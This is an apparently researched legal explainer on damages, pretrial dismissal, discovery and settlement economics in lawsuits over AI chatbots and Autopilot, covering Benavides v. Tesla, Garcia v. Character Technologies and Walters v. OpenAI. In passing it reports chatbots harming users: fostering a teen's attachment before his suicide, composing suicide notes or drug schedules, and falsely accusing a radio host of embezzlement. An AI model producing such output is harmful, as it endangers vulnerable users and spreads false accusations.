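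After a death, the estate's claim covers losses before the death, such as hospital bills, and the relatives' claim covers lost support, household help and companionship. In California, only the estate's claim can lead to punitive damages. When a teenager dies, the parents have usually lost little financial support, so nearly all of their own claim is for lost companionship, which an American jury may value in the millions. In England, the parents of an unmarried child under 18 share a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020, so a family like the Raines would have little financial reason to sue there.

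### Awards that need no measured loss

If a defendant violates the plaintiff's rights without causing her any loss, as in a harmless trespass, the court can award nominal damages, often one dollar or one pound.

Statutory damages are larger. A legislature sets an amount or a range for each violation or victim, and the plaintiff does not have to prove how much she lost. In the *TransUnion* case about false terrorist alerts, the jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total, before the Supreme Court removed most of the class.

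American copyright law allows statutory damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 480,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 a book. The minimum of $750 a book would have come to about $360 million.

Few statutes set a dollar amount for injuries that chatbots cause. One exception is a California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can claim the greater of her actual loss or $1,000 per violation.

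### When others share the blame

If the plaintiff was also careless, most courts reduce her damages by her share of the blame. This is called comparative fault, or contributory negligence in English law. A plaintiff who loses £100,000 and bears 40% of the blame receives £60,000. California applies the reduction however large her share is. In most states she gets nothing once her share passes half, and a few, including Virginia and Maryland, still award nothing to a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault.

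The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this defence to its final statement on AI. In its example, reported by Mishcon de Reya, a driver asks an AI system for a route and follows it despite knowing that it involves serious hazards another road would avoid. A court would probably reduce his damages. The reduction depends on what he knew, so a driver with no reason to doubt the route would have a much better claim to full compensation. Courts also expect less care from children than from adults, which would matter in many chatbot cases.

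Several defendants may share the rest of the blame, and one of them may be unable to pay. Suppose a clinic runs a developer's chatbot, which tells a patient to double his dose. He does so even though the leaflet in the box warns against it. His injury costs him $700,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and the jury adds $300,000 for pain. It assigns 50% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the developer and 20% to the patient. His 20% share reduces his claim to $800,000, but the clinic is bankrupt and has no insurance.

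| Rule | Developer pays | Patient's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the whole sum (England) | $800,000 | Nothing |
| Each owes all the economic loss but only its share of the rest (California, in negligence) | $650,000 | $150,000 |
| The developer and the patient split the clinic's share in proportion to their fault (some states) | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Each owes only its own share (Florida, in most cases) | $300,000 | $500,000 |

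The English rule, called joint and several liability, protects the patient but makes the developer pay for the clinic's mistake. The developer can ask the clinic to repay $500,000, but in this example the clinic has no money. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an English hospital that deploys an AI and compensates a patient may likewise recover money from the AI's developer, either under their contract or under a 1978 statute on contribution between wrongdoers.

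### Punitive damages

American juries can add punitive damages to punish a defendant and deter others. Most states require something like malice, fraud or a conscious disregard for other people's safety, rather than ordinary carelessness, and many require proof stronger than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". An AI developer would be most at risk of punitive damages if its own staff had warned that a model was dangerous and managers had released it anyway.

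The Constitution limits punitive damages. Ira Gore bought a new BMW and later discovered that the company had repainted it to hide damage and hadn't told him. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that even the reduced award was "grossly excessive". It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the state imposes for similar conduct.

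*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the comparison between punitive damages and harm more precise. A Utah couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against them. The Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, although it may treat those injuries as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. A user who sues over harm from a chatbot therefore cannot collect punitive damages for the harm it did to other people.

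A judge who finds an award too high often lets the plaintiff choose between a smaller sum and a new trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a jury awarded Owen Diaz $6.9 million in compensation and $130 million in punitive damages for racist abuse at a Tesla factory, and the judge later cut these to $1.5 million and $13.5 million. Diaz refused the reduced award, and in 2023 a second jury gave him about $3.2 million in total.

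English courts rarely award punitive damages, which they call exemplary damages. *Rookes v Barnard* (1964) confined them to oppressive conduct by government officials, wrongs a defendant commits because it expects the profit to exceed the compensation, and cases where a statute allows them. An AI developer might therefore have to pay them if it had calculated that breaking the law and compensating the victims would be cheaper than complying, but usually not if it had only been reckless. If the victim has died, the estate cannot claim them.

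### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest test of these rules so far in a case about automated driving is a lawsuit over a Florida crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

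Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it was not designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In August 2025 a Miami jury put the compensation at $129 million, made up of $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes only its own share:

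0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury imposed another $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which news reports round to $243 million. Adding the $200 million to the full $129 million would overstate Tesla's total as $329 million, because the $129 million includes McGee's share. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) gives the correct figure.

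Being bystanders helped the plaintiffs. As Marquette University Law School points out, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame would have collected nothing.

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out or reduce the verdict. The company complained that the jury had awarded $129 million in compensation, $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested. It said Angulo could still walk and drive, and cited a Florida plane-crash victim with worse injuries who had received the equivalent of $13.5 million. It wanted the compensation cut to $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

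The dispute over punitive damages involves more money. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. According to the defence law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a central question was whether Tesla's marketing had overstated what Autopilot could safely do. Tesla replied that the system met every industry standard, that it warned drivers to pay attention, and that since 2016 a "three strikes" rule had switched Autopilot off for inattentive drivers. It also relied on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished that case because it concerned whether a plaintiff could add a punitive claim before trial, not what a jury had found after hearing the evidence.

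Tesla also objected that the plaintiffs had dwelt on missing crash data, which Bloom had ruled irrelevant to punishment. One of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses, Missy Cummings, gave this objection some support when she said on a podcast that she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Bloom still sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations in the lawsuit, after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

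Even if Tesla deserved punishment, the amount may be too high. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and the two sides disagree about whether to apply the cap to Tesla's $42.57 million share or the full $129 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so the award would stand under that reading. Tesla argues that this reading could produce absurd results. For example, a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

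| If the appeal court decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| The Constitution allows only an equal sum | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Florida law allows no punishment here | Nothing | $42.57 million |

Tesla's argument about the cap may be its safest, because Florida's Supreme Court used the reduced figure when it reviewed a punitive award against a tobacco company in 2023. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, thinks that ruling effectively settles the question. Tesla was more careful in its own motion, conceding that the court had not expressly interpreted the cap.

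Tesla's comparison with civil penalties is weaker. The company points out that the award is more than 9,500 times the $21,000 federal penalty for a safety violation in one vehicle. But the same statute allows penalties of more than $100 million for a related series of violations, and Tesla sold the same design to many customers. Tesla responds that a jury cannot punish it for cars other than McGee's.

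On 20 February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is also suing OpenAI, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. Alabama and Georgia joined him. Business groups filed a brief arguing that such awards will make manufacturers abandon new safety technology (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

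### Orders to act or stop acting

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Judges generally grant one only when money would not be an adequate remedy. A company that disobeys an injunction can face heavy fines for contempt of court.

The San Francisco woman who feared violence from her former boyfriend needed protection before any violence occurred. She alleged that OpenAI's safety software had deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee had restored it the next day. On 13 April 2026, days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge also ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April.

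That order was easy to write and easy to check, because it concerned one account that OpenAI had already suspended. It could not stop the man from using another company's chatbot. An order to make a model safe would be much harder to enforce, since the judge would have to define "safe" and find a way to test for it. Florida's request for a pause in developing new models is clearer, but a pause would affect millions of people who have no part in the case.

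### Harms that are hard to price

Some losses are real but hard to calculate. Suppose biased software rejects a job applicant 100 times. If fair screening would have given her an independent 3% chance of an offer each time, she probably would not have gotten any particular job, but her chance of getting at least one offer would have been 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The court would have to guess which job she would have taken, what it paid and how long she would have kept it.

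A deleted database can be valued in several ways. The owner may have spent $500,000 collecting the records, while a competitor would pay only $50,000 for them and the business might lose $2 million without them. A court has to choose between the original cost, the market price and the business loss, without compensating the owner twice for the same loss.

Psychiatric injuries are hard to compensate accurately because they can recur after a court has made its award, which is usually final. If a man who recovered from a chatbot-related psychosis has a 20% chance of a relapse costing £200,000, an English judge might add £40,000 for the risk. This would leave him £160,000 short if he relapsed, and he would keep the money even if he stayed well. English courts can sometimes let a plaintiff seek further damages if a specified serious deterioration occurs, which suits illnesses that may recur better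 than a single award does.

Damages are even harder to measure when someone spends two years confiding in a chatbot instead of making friends. That person may have no bills, lost wages or diagnosis, and nobody can say what those friendships would have been like. If a catastrophe killed millions, courts would have methods for valuing each death, but the total would exceed what any company could pay.

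## How courts remove weak claims before trial

Few plaintiffs reach an award of damages. A defendant can ask the judge at several points to end a claim, and the plaintiff has to show more each time.

| Stage | What the judge assumes | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The facts in the complaint are true | Those facts would amount to a legal wrong |
| Expert screening | Nothing | Her expert's method is probably reliable |
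| Summary judgment | A jury would believe her evidence | A reasonable jury could find for her on every element |
| Trial | Nothing | Every element is more likely than not |
| Appeal, if she won | The jury was entitled to its view of the evidence | The trial judge made no legal mistake that changed the result |

### The motion to dismiss

A motion to dismiss tests only the complaint. Rudeness is not a tort, so if a man sued a developer because its chatbot was rude to him, the judge could dismiss the case without finding out whether the chatbot had been rude.

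Federal judges also ask whether the claim is plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. Their main evidence was that the companies had not competed, but each company might have decided that on its own. The Supreme Court held this was not enough, partly because discovery in such a case is expensive.

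In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks alleged that the US Attorney General had approved harsh detention because of the detainees' religion and race. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a judge need not accept a bare conclusion like this as true. The judge sets such conclusions aside and asks whether the remaining alleged facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable.

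In a suit over a chatbot, the judge must assume that a factual allegation such as "the company cut its safety testing from months to a week" is true, but not a conclusion such as "the company was negligent." The claim doesn't have to be more likely than not at this stage, but it must be plausible. For example, a judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once but still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets.

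California's state courts, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, use a more lenient test called a demurrer. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, even if they seem improbable, and normally lets the plaintiff rewrite a fixable claim. In March 2024 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles social-media cases, permanently dismissed a claim for sex and age discrimination but let the plaintiffs rewrite one for failure to warn, according to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer to Claims for Sex and Age Discrimination* (2024). She had already dismissed their product liability claims but allowed the negligence claim, as she recounted in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). K.G.M. later won her verdict on negligence.

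An English judge can strike out a claim that has no reasonable legal basis, or give summary judgment against one with no real prospect of success. Judges are wary of doing this where the law is still developing, because they prefer to settle new legal questions on proven facts. That caution would help the first plaintiffs who sue over AI.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones* and then killed himself. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed past this stage and gave her reasons in *Order* (2025). She assumed throughout that Garcia's allegations were true.

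The company argued that its app was a service, so product liability could not apply. Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, but held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to block indecent content, and made its characters stutter and say "Uhm" like real people. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. That reasoning is generous to Garcia, since the company could reply that the words did the harm.

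On the negligence claim, the company argued that it had no special relationship with Setzer that would oblige it to prevent his suicide. Conway found that it had a duty anyway, because Florida law requires anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others to take precautions.

Garcia had to allege very little about causation. For her claim about missing warnings, she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The company objected that she had not described any habit of monitoring his technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no rule that required her to. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that she would have kept him off the app. The company could also have pointed out that a therapist had diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder, although by her account those problems began after he started using the app.

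Google was also a defendant. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on a chatbot model that the company refused to release, citing its safety policies. Garcia alleged that the app's model originated in that work and that the app could not have run without computing services Google tailored to it. Conway held that, on these alleged facts, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing, because Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that Google told Law360 it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it. The article also says the court found "sufficient evidence" of Google's role, but Conway had only allegations on that point, not evidence.

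One claim, based on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16, survived mainly because both sides had offered only bare assertions about whether the chats qualified. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of distress because Florida courts typically require physical contact, and the alleged conduct was aimed at her son while she was not present.

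Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said the court "did not pick winners or losers". Law professor Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties settled before anyone had to prove the allegations.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal defences could end many American suits regardless of their facts. In *Order Granting and Denying in Part*, the judge in the federal social-media cases noted that she would not need to analyse anything else if the companies were right about both defences.

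**Section 230**, part of a 1996 statute on internet communications, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about his neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum. The protection does not cover anyone who helped create the information, even in part.

A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's question. That argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it composes a suicide note or a drug schedule that nobody had written before. The statute's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Plaintiffs also argue that they are suing over design rather than information. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product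 Liability Claims*, they point to features such as a humanlike manner and a lasting memory of the user.

Conway's ruling did not address Section 230, and the closest decisions concern social media. Kuhl has repeatedly refused to end the Los Angeles cases under the statute. In July 2024 she went through the platforms' features to decide which ones could support a claim. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that she rejected the defence again in November 2025, when she sent three cases to trial. When Meta raised it before K.G.M.'s trial, Kuhl replied that the company had brought no new argument or authority that persuaded her. Meta's appeal against the K.G.M. verdict could lead to a ruling that binds trial judges throughout California, including the one in charge of the ChatGPT cases.

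**The First Amendment** limits private lawsuits over speech as well as criminal laws against it. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a dead Marine had won millions of dollars from a church that picketed near his son's funeral. The Supreme Court ruled that the church did not have to pay because its signs were protected speech on public issues.

Calvert thinks the free-speech defence may be the ultimate issue for chatbots. If their output is protected speech, most tort claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could show unlawful incitement, which means words intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A family suing over a suicide could hardly ever show that. The free-speech group FIRE, which supported Character.AI's request for an early appeal, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI output deserves the same protection as expression people create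 with any other tool.

Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech. They had compared the chatbots to video-game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without saying which similarities mattered. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model. Conway left the question open, saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE called her analysis cursory.

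Even if chatbot output is speech, the defence might not cover all of it. Courts can award damages for some harmful speech, including defamation and a doctor's careless advice. The widow whose husband followed a pharmacy chatbot's advice could argue that her case is much closer to malpractice than to picketing.

The two defences are also hard to combine, because a company using Section 230 argues that the words came from somebody else, while a company claiming free speech for itself has to treat them as its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. A chatbot company can partly avoid this problem by relying on its users' free speech rights, as Character.AI did. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit over the Florida State University shooting,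 but no ruling on it had been reported by early December 2026.

Defendants in England have nothing as broad as either defence. Human-rights law there protects free expression, but judges can balance it against other people's rights.

A claim that gets past these defences may still not reach a jury. Mondaq describes a case in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

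### How discovery can change a case

A plaintiff whose claim survives can start to see the defendant's records. In federal court she can demand anything relevant to the claims or defences, unless it is privileged or producing it would cost too much for its value to the case. In a chatbot case she would probably ask for access to the model, test results, complaints about similar incidents and messages about the launch date. Her lawyers can then question the company's engineers under oath. English parties also have to disclose documents that hurt their own case, but English lawyers do not normally question witnesses before trial.

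Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt skidded into another car on a wet road. The police thought she had been driving too fast, so her parents' case looked poor. But her car's computer showed that the ignition had slipped out of the "run" position just before the crash. An engineer working for the family compared her ignition switch with a newer one and found that General Motors had strengthened the part without changing the part number. The family's lawyer obtained internal records showing that GM's engineers had known for years that the key could slip, and he questioned the switch's designer under oath about the change. GM settled in 2013. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch, and its compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths.

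A single document can have a large effect. Suppose a neutral observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer was careless, which is odds of 1 to 4. Half of careless developers have an email in which a safety engineer warned managers about the exact failure, but only 5% of careful ones do. The email is therefore ten times as likely to exist if the developer was careless:

Odds after finding the email = (1/4) × (50%/5%) = 2.5, or a probability of 71%

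If a thorough search finds no such email, the probability falls instead:

Odds after finding none = (1/4) × (50%/95%) = 0.13, or a probability of about 12%

Under the *Twombly* rule, a federal plaintiff needs specific facts to reach discovery, but she may be unable to get those facts without it. Journalists, whistleblowers and earlier lawsuits sometimes supply them. When the app's founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, Conway gave Garcia some help by letting her use discovery to investigate their connection to the company before they could raise the argument again.

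Companies dislike discovery for the same reasons that plaintiffs want it. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who are defence lawyers, write in *USA Trends and Developments* that claims about design expose a company to wide discovery into its decisions, testing and risk assessments, even if the company eventually wins.

### Trade secrets and sealed records

AI companies treat their model weights, training data and safety filters as trade secrets. Federal judges do not let a company withhold relevant evidence just because it is secret, but they can restrict who sees it. A judge might let only the plaintiff's lawyers and approved experts read the files, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection.

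These restrictions make the case slower and more expensive. They also shrink the pool of experts, because many of the people who understand these models work for competitors, and a company will object to showing them its model. Users' privacy causes further disputes. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company fought an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and lost in January 2026. A company can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, although it cannot make an ordinary safety test privileged by copying a lawyer on the results.

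The public usually cannot see what the parties exchange in discovery. Papers filed with the court are normally open, but a judge can seal them. In Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI in Georgia, the judge sealed part of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University, which was not a party, asked her to open it, and neither Walters nor OpenAI objected. According to Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), nobody had shown that the harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. Without the clinic's request, the records might have stayed sealed because neither party had a reason to open them.

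Secrecy matters most to people outside the case. If one family's lawyers find a damaging test result under a confidentiality order, the next family may have to spend another year looking for it. The Meltons' 2013 settlement with GM was confidential, and GM did not begin the recall until five months later.

### Screening the experts

Experts can use material from discovery, but the judge decides whether a jury may hear their opinions. The main federal ruling, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), came from an earlier round of the litigation over a morning-sickness drug. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it gives wrong answers.

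Some judges still left weak expert opinions for the jury to sort out. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, now expressly requires the side offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. California judges follow the state Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Sargon*, which also lets them exclude speculative opinions. English judges control expert evidence too, but because they have no jury to mislead, they more often hear a doubtful opinion and give it little weight.

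An expert who replays a conversation with a chatbot 1,000 times is using a method that others can repeat. If the model gives a dangerous answer in 90 of the runs, she can report a rate of 9%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. With only two runs, she could say very little about the rate. A judge might exclude even a careful experiment if the expert ran it on a later version of the model than the one in the original conversation.

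Losing an expert can end a plaintiff's case, because a jury cannot decide without expert testimony whether a drug causes cancer or a chatbot causes psychosis. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida excluded the plaintiffs' experts on whether the heartburn drug Zantac could cause cancer. Her ruling ended thousands of claims before any of them reached a jury in that court.

### Summary judgment and *Walters v. OpenAI*

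At summary judgment, the judge uses documents and sworn testimony, rather than allegations, to decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The judge views this evidence in the light most favourable to her and does not decide who is telling the truth.

Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, reached this stage in 2025. Two years earlier a journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ABA Journal reports that the chatbot falsely said Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. OpenAI had tried three times to have the case dismissed, according to a brief that Walters filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused the last of these motions without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's ruling appeared, she gave OpenAI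 summary judgment. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her grounds:

- **The words were not defamatory in context.** Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.
- **Walters had no evidence of negligence.** He did not show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would invent things, but Cason said this would amount to strict liability.
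- **OpenAI had not acted with "actual malice".** As a public figure, Walters had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered nothing to rebut him.
- **There were no damages to award.** Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

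Discovery hurt the plaintiff here, since his own testimony disposed of his damages.

A chatbot company could still be liable for a false statement after the Walters ruling, which depends heavily on the fact that the reader did not believe what he read. A job applicant rejected because an employer believed the same accusation would have a stronger case and a real loss. The negligence ground is also narrower than it looks, because Walters lost for lack of evidence. Goldman notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet. A future plaintiff could respond with expert testimony and cite The T.J. Hooper, in which tugs were faulted for lacking radios even though carrying them was not standard in the industry.

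### Trial and appeal

If no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, a judge can still rule against her after hearing her evidence, before the jury decides, or overturn a verdict in her favor. Meta and Tesla both asked for their verdicts to be overturned after losing, and both trial judges refused.

Appeal judges decide legal questions for themselves but rarely disturb a jury's view of the facts. The timing of appeals favours plaintiffs in one respect, because a plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal straight away, while a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss normally has to go through discovery and trial first. Character.AI asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal early on the free speech question, but the case settled without an appeals court deciding it.

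### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The largest group of suits against OpenAI, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 in San Francisco, is still near the beginning of this process. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action, but one judge handles the questions the cases share.

In late 2025, seven plaintiffs or families asked to have their lawsuits coordinated. Their lawyers told the California Superior Court that the suits involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, and would require terabytes of records. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases and put them on hold. Until a coordination judge took over, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the complaints. *California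 Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, March 2026) described an initial batch of ten.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the ChatGPT product liability cases, in which Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI. In August he approved four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee to run the plaintiffs' side, and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits.

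So far, the reported decisions concern only how to organise the litigation. By early December, no reported ruling had decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed these users a duty, whether the chatbot caused their injuries, or whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the company. OpenAI has already answered the Raines' complaint, so the court may first test their case at summary judgment.

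Other judges may reach some of these questions first. Before California filed its own suit in November, Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts due to consider similar claims by attorneys general. Schulman would have to follow a decision by a California appeals court, but not one by a trial judge in Iowa or Florida.

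## How the strength of a case decides whether it is brought and what it settles for

Most suits end without a trial. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, reports that this was true of almost 98% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2001 and more than 96% of civil cases in state courts. Trials were more common in 1962, when 11.5% of federal civil cases reached one, according to the law professor Marc Galanter.

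Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Many of the cases that don't settle end in a judge's ruling. The strength of a case matters even when no court assesses it, because the plaintiff has to estimate it before deciding whether to sue, and the defendant before deciding how much to offer.

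### What a claim is worth

Suppose a man becomes psychotic after months of talking to a chatbot, and would receive $5 million if he won. His lawyer thinks he has a 60% chance of surviving the motion to dismiss, then a 50% chance of surviving summary judgment, then a 50% chance of persuading a jury that the chatbot caused his illness:

Chance of winning = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

Expected award = 0.15 × $5 million = $750,000

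He expects to spend $400,000 on lawyers and experts, and the company expects to spend $600,000. On average, continuing the case would therefore be worth $350,000 to him and cost the company $1.35 million. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off. They could settle anywhere in that range, but a man with unpaid hospital bills may take a low offer because he cannot wait.

He probably cannot find the $400,000 to pursue the case either. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer pays the costs and takes a share of whatever the client recovers. A 40% share of $750,000 is $300,000, so a lawyer who expects to fight the case to the end would lose $100,000 and should turn it down. Nobody brings the claim, even though it is worth more than it costs to pursue.

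Under the English rule that the loser pays both sides' costs, and assuming those costs are the same however the case ends, the plaintiff's expected result is:

0.15 × $5 million − 0.85 × $1 million = −$100,000

This figure fits a business suing over a deleted database better than the man in the example. In an English injury claim, he would usually not owe the company's costs if he lost, but could still recover his own if he won. His expected result would then be $410,000, better than under the American rule.

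All these figures depend on the estimated chance that the jury accepts that the chatbot caused the illness, which is the only input that varies in the table.

| | 20% chance on causation | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of winning | 6% | 15% | 24% |
| Expected award | $300,000 | $750,000 | $1.2 million |
| Value to the plaintiff of fighting on | −$100,000 | $350,000 | $800,000 |
| Most the company should pay | $900,000 | $1.35 million | $1.8 million |
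| Contingency lawyer's expected profit | −$280,000 | −$100,000 | $80,000 |
| Plaintiff's expected result if the loser pays all costs | −$640,000 | −$100,000 | $440,000 |

The lawyer breaks even when the chance of proving causation reaches two in three. Whether the man gets a lawyer could therefore depend on having an expert who can show that a missing safeguard would have changed the chatbot's answers.

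The value also changes as the case proceeds. If he survives the motion to dismiss, his overall chance of winning rises from 15% to 25% and his expected award to $1.25 million. If he also survives summary judgment, the figures rise to 50% and $2.5 million. This is one reason defendants often settle soon after losing a ruling, or just before a trial.

A strong case can still be a poor investment. A 90% chance of winning $200,000 has an expected value of $180,000, which doesn't justify spending $400,000 to pursue it.

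### Why some cases are tried anyway

If both sides put his chance at 15%, they can save $1 million in costs by settling. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner, writing between 1971 and 1973, explained trials as the result of disagreement. In their model, the parties go to trial when:

(plaintiff's estimate of his chance − defendant's estimate of it) × damages > both sides' trial costs

In the example, the case will go to trial only if the man's estimate of his chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the company's. If he thinks he has a 40% chance and the company thinks he has 15%, he will want at least $1.6 million and the company will pay no more than $1.35 million. If both think he has a 40% chance, they can settle for a larger sum. Shavell points out that a plaintiff's confidence leads to trial only when the defendant does not share it.

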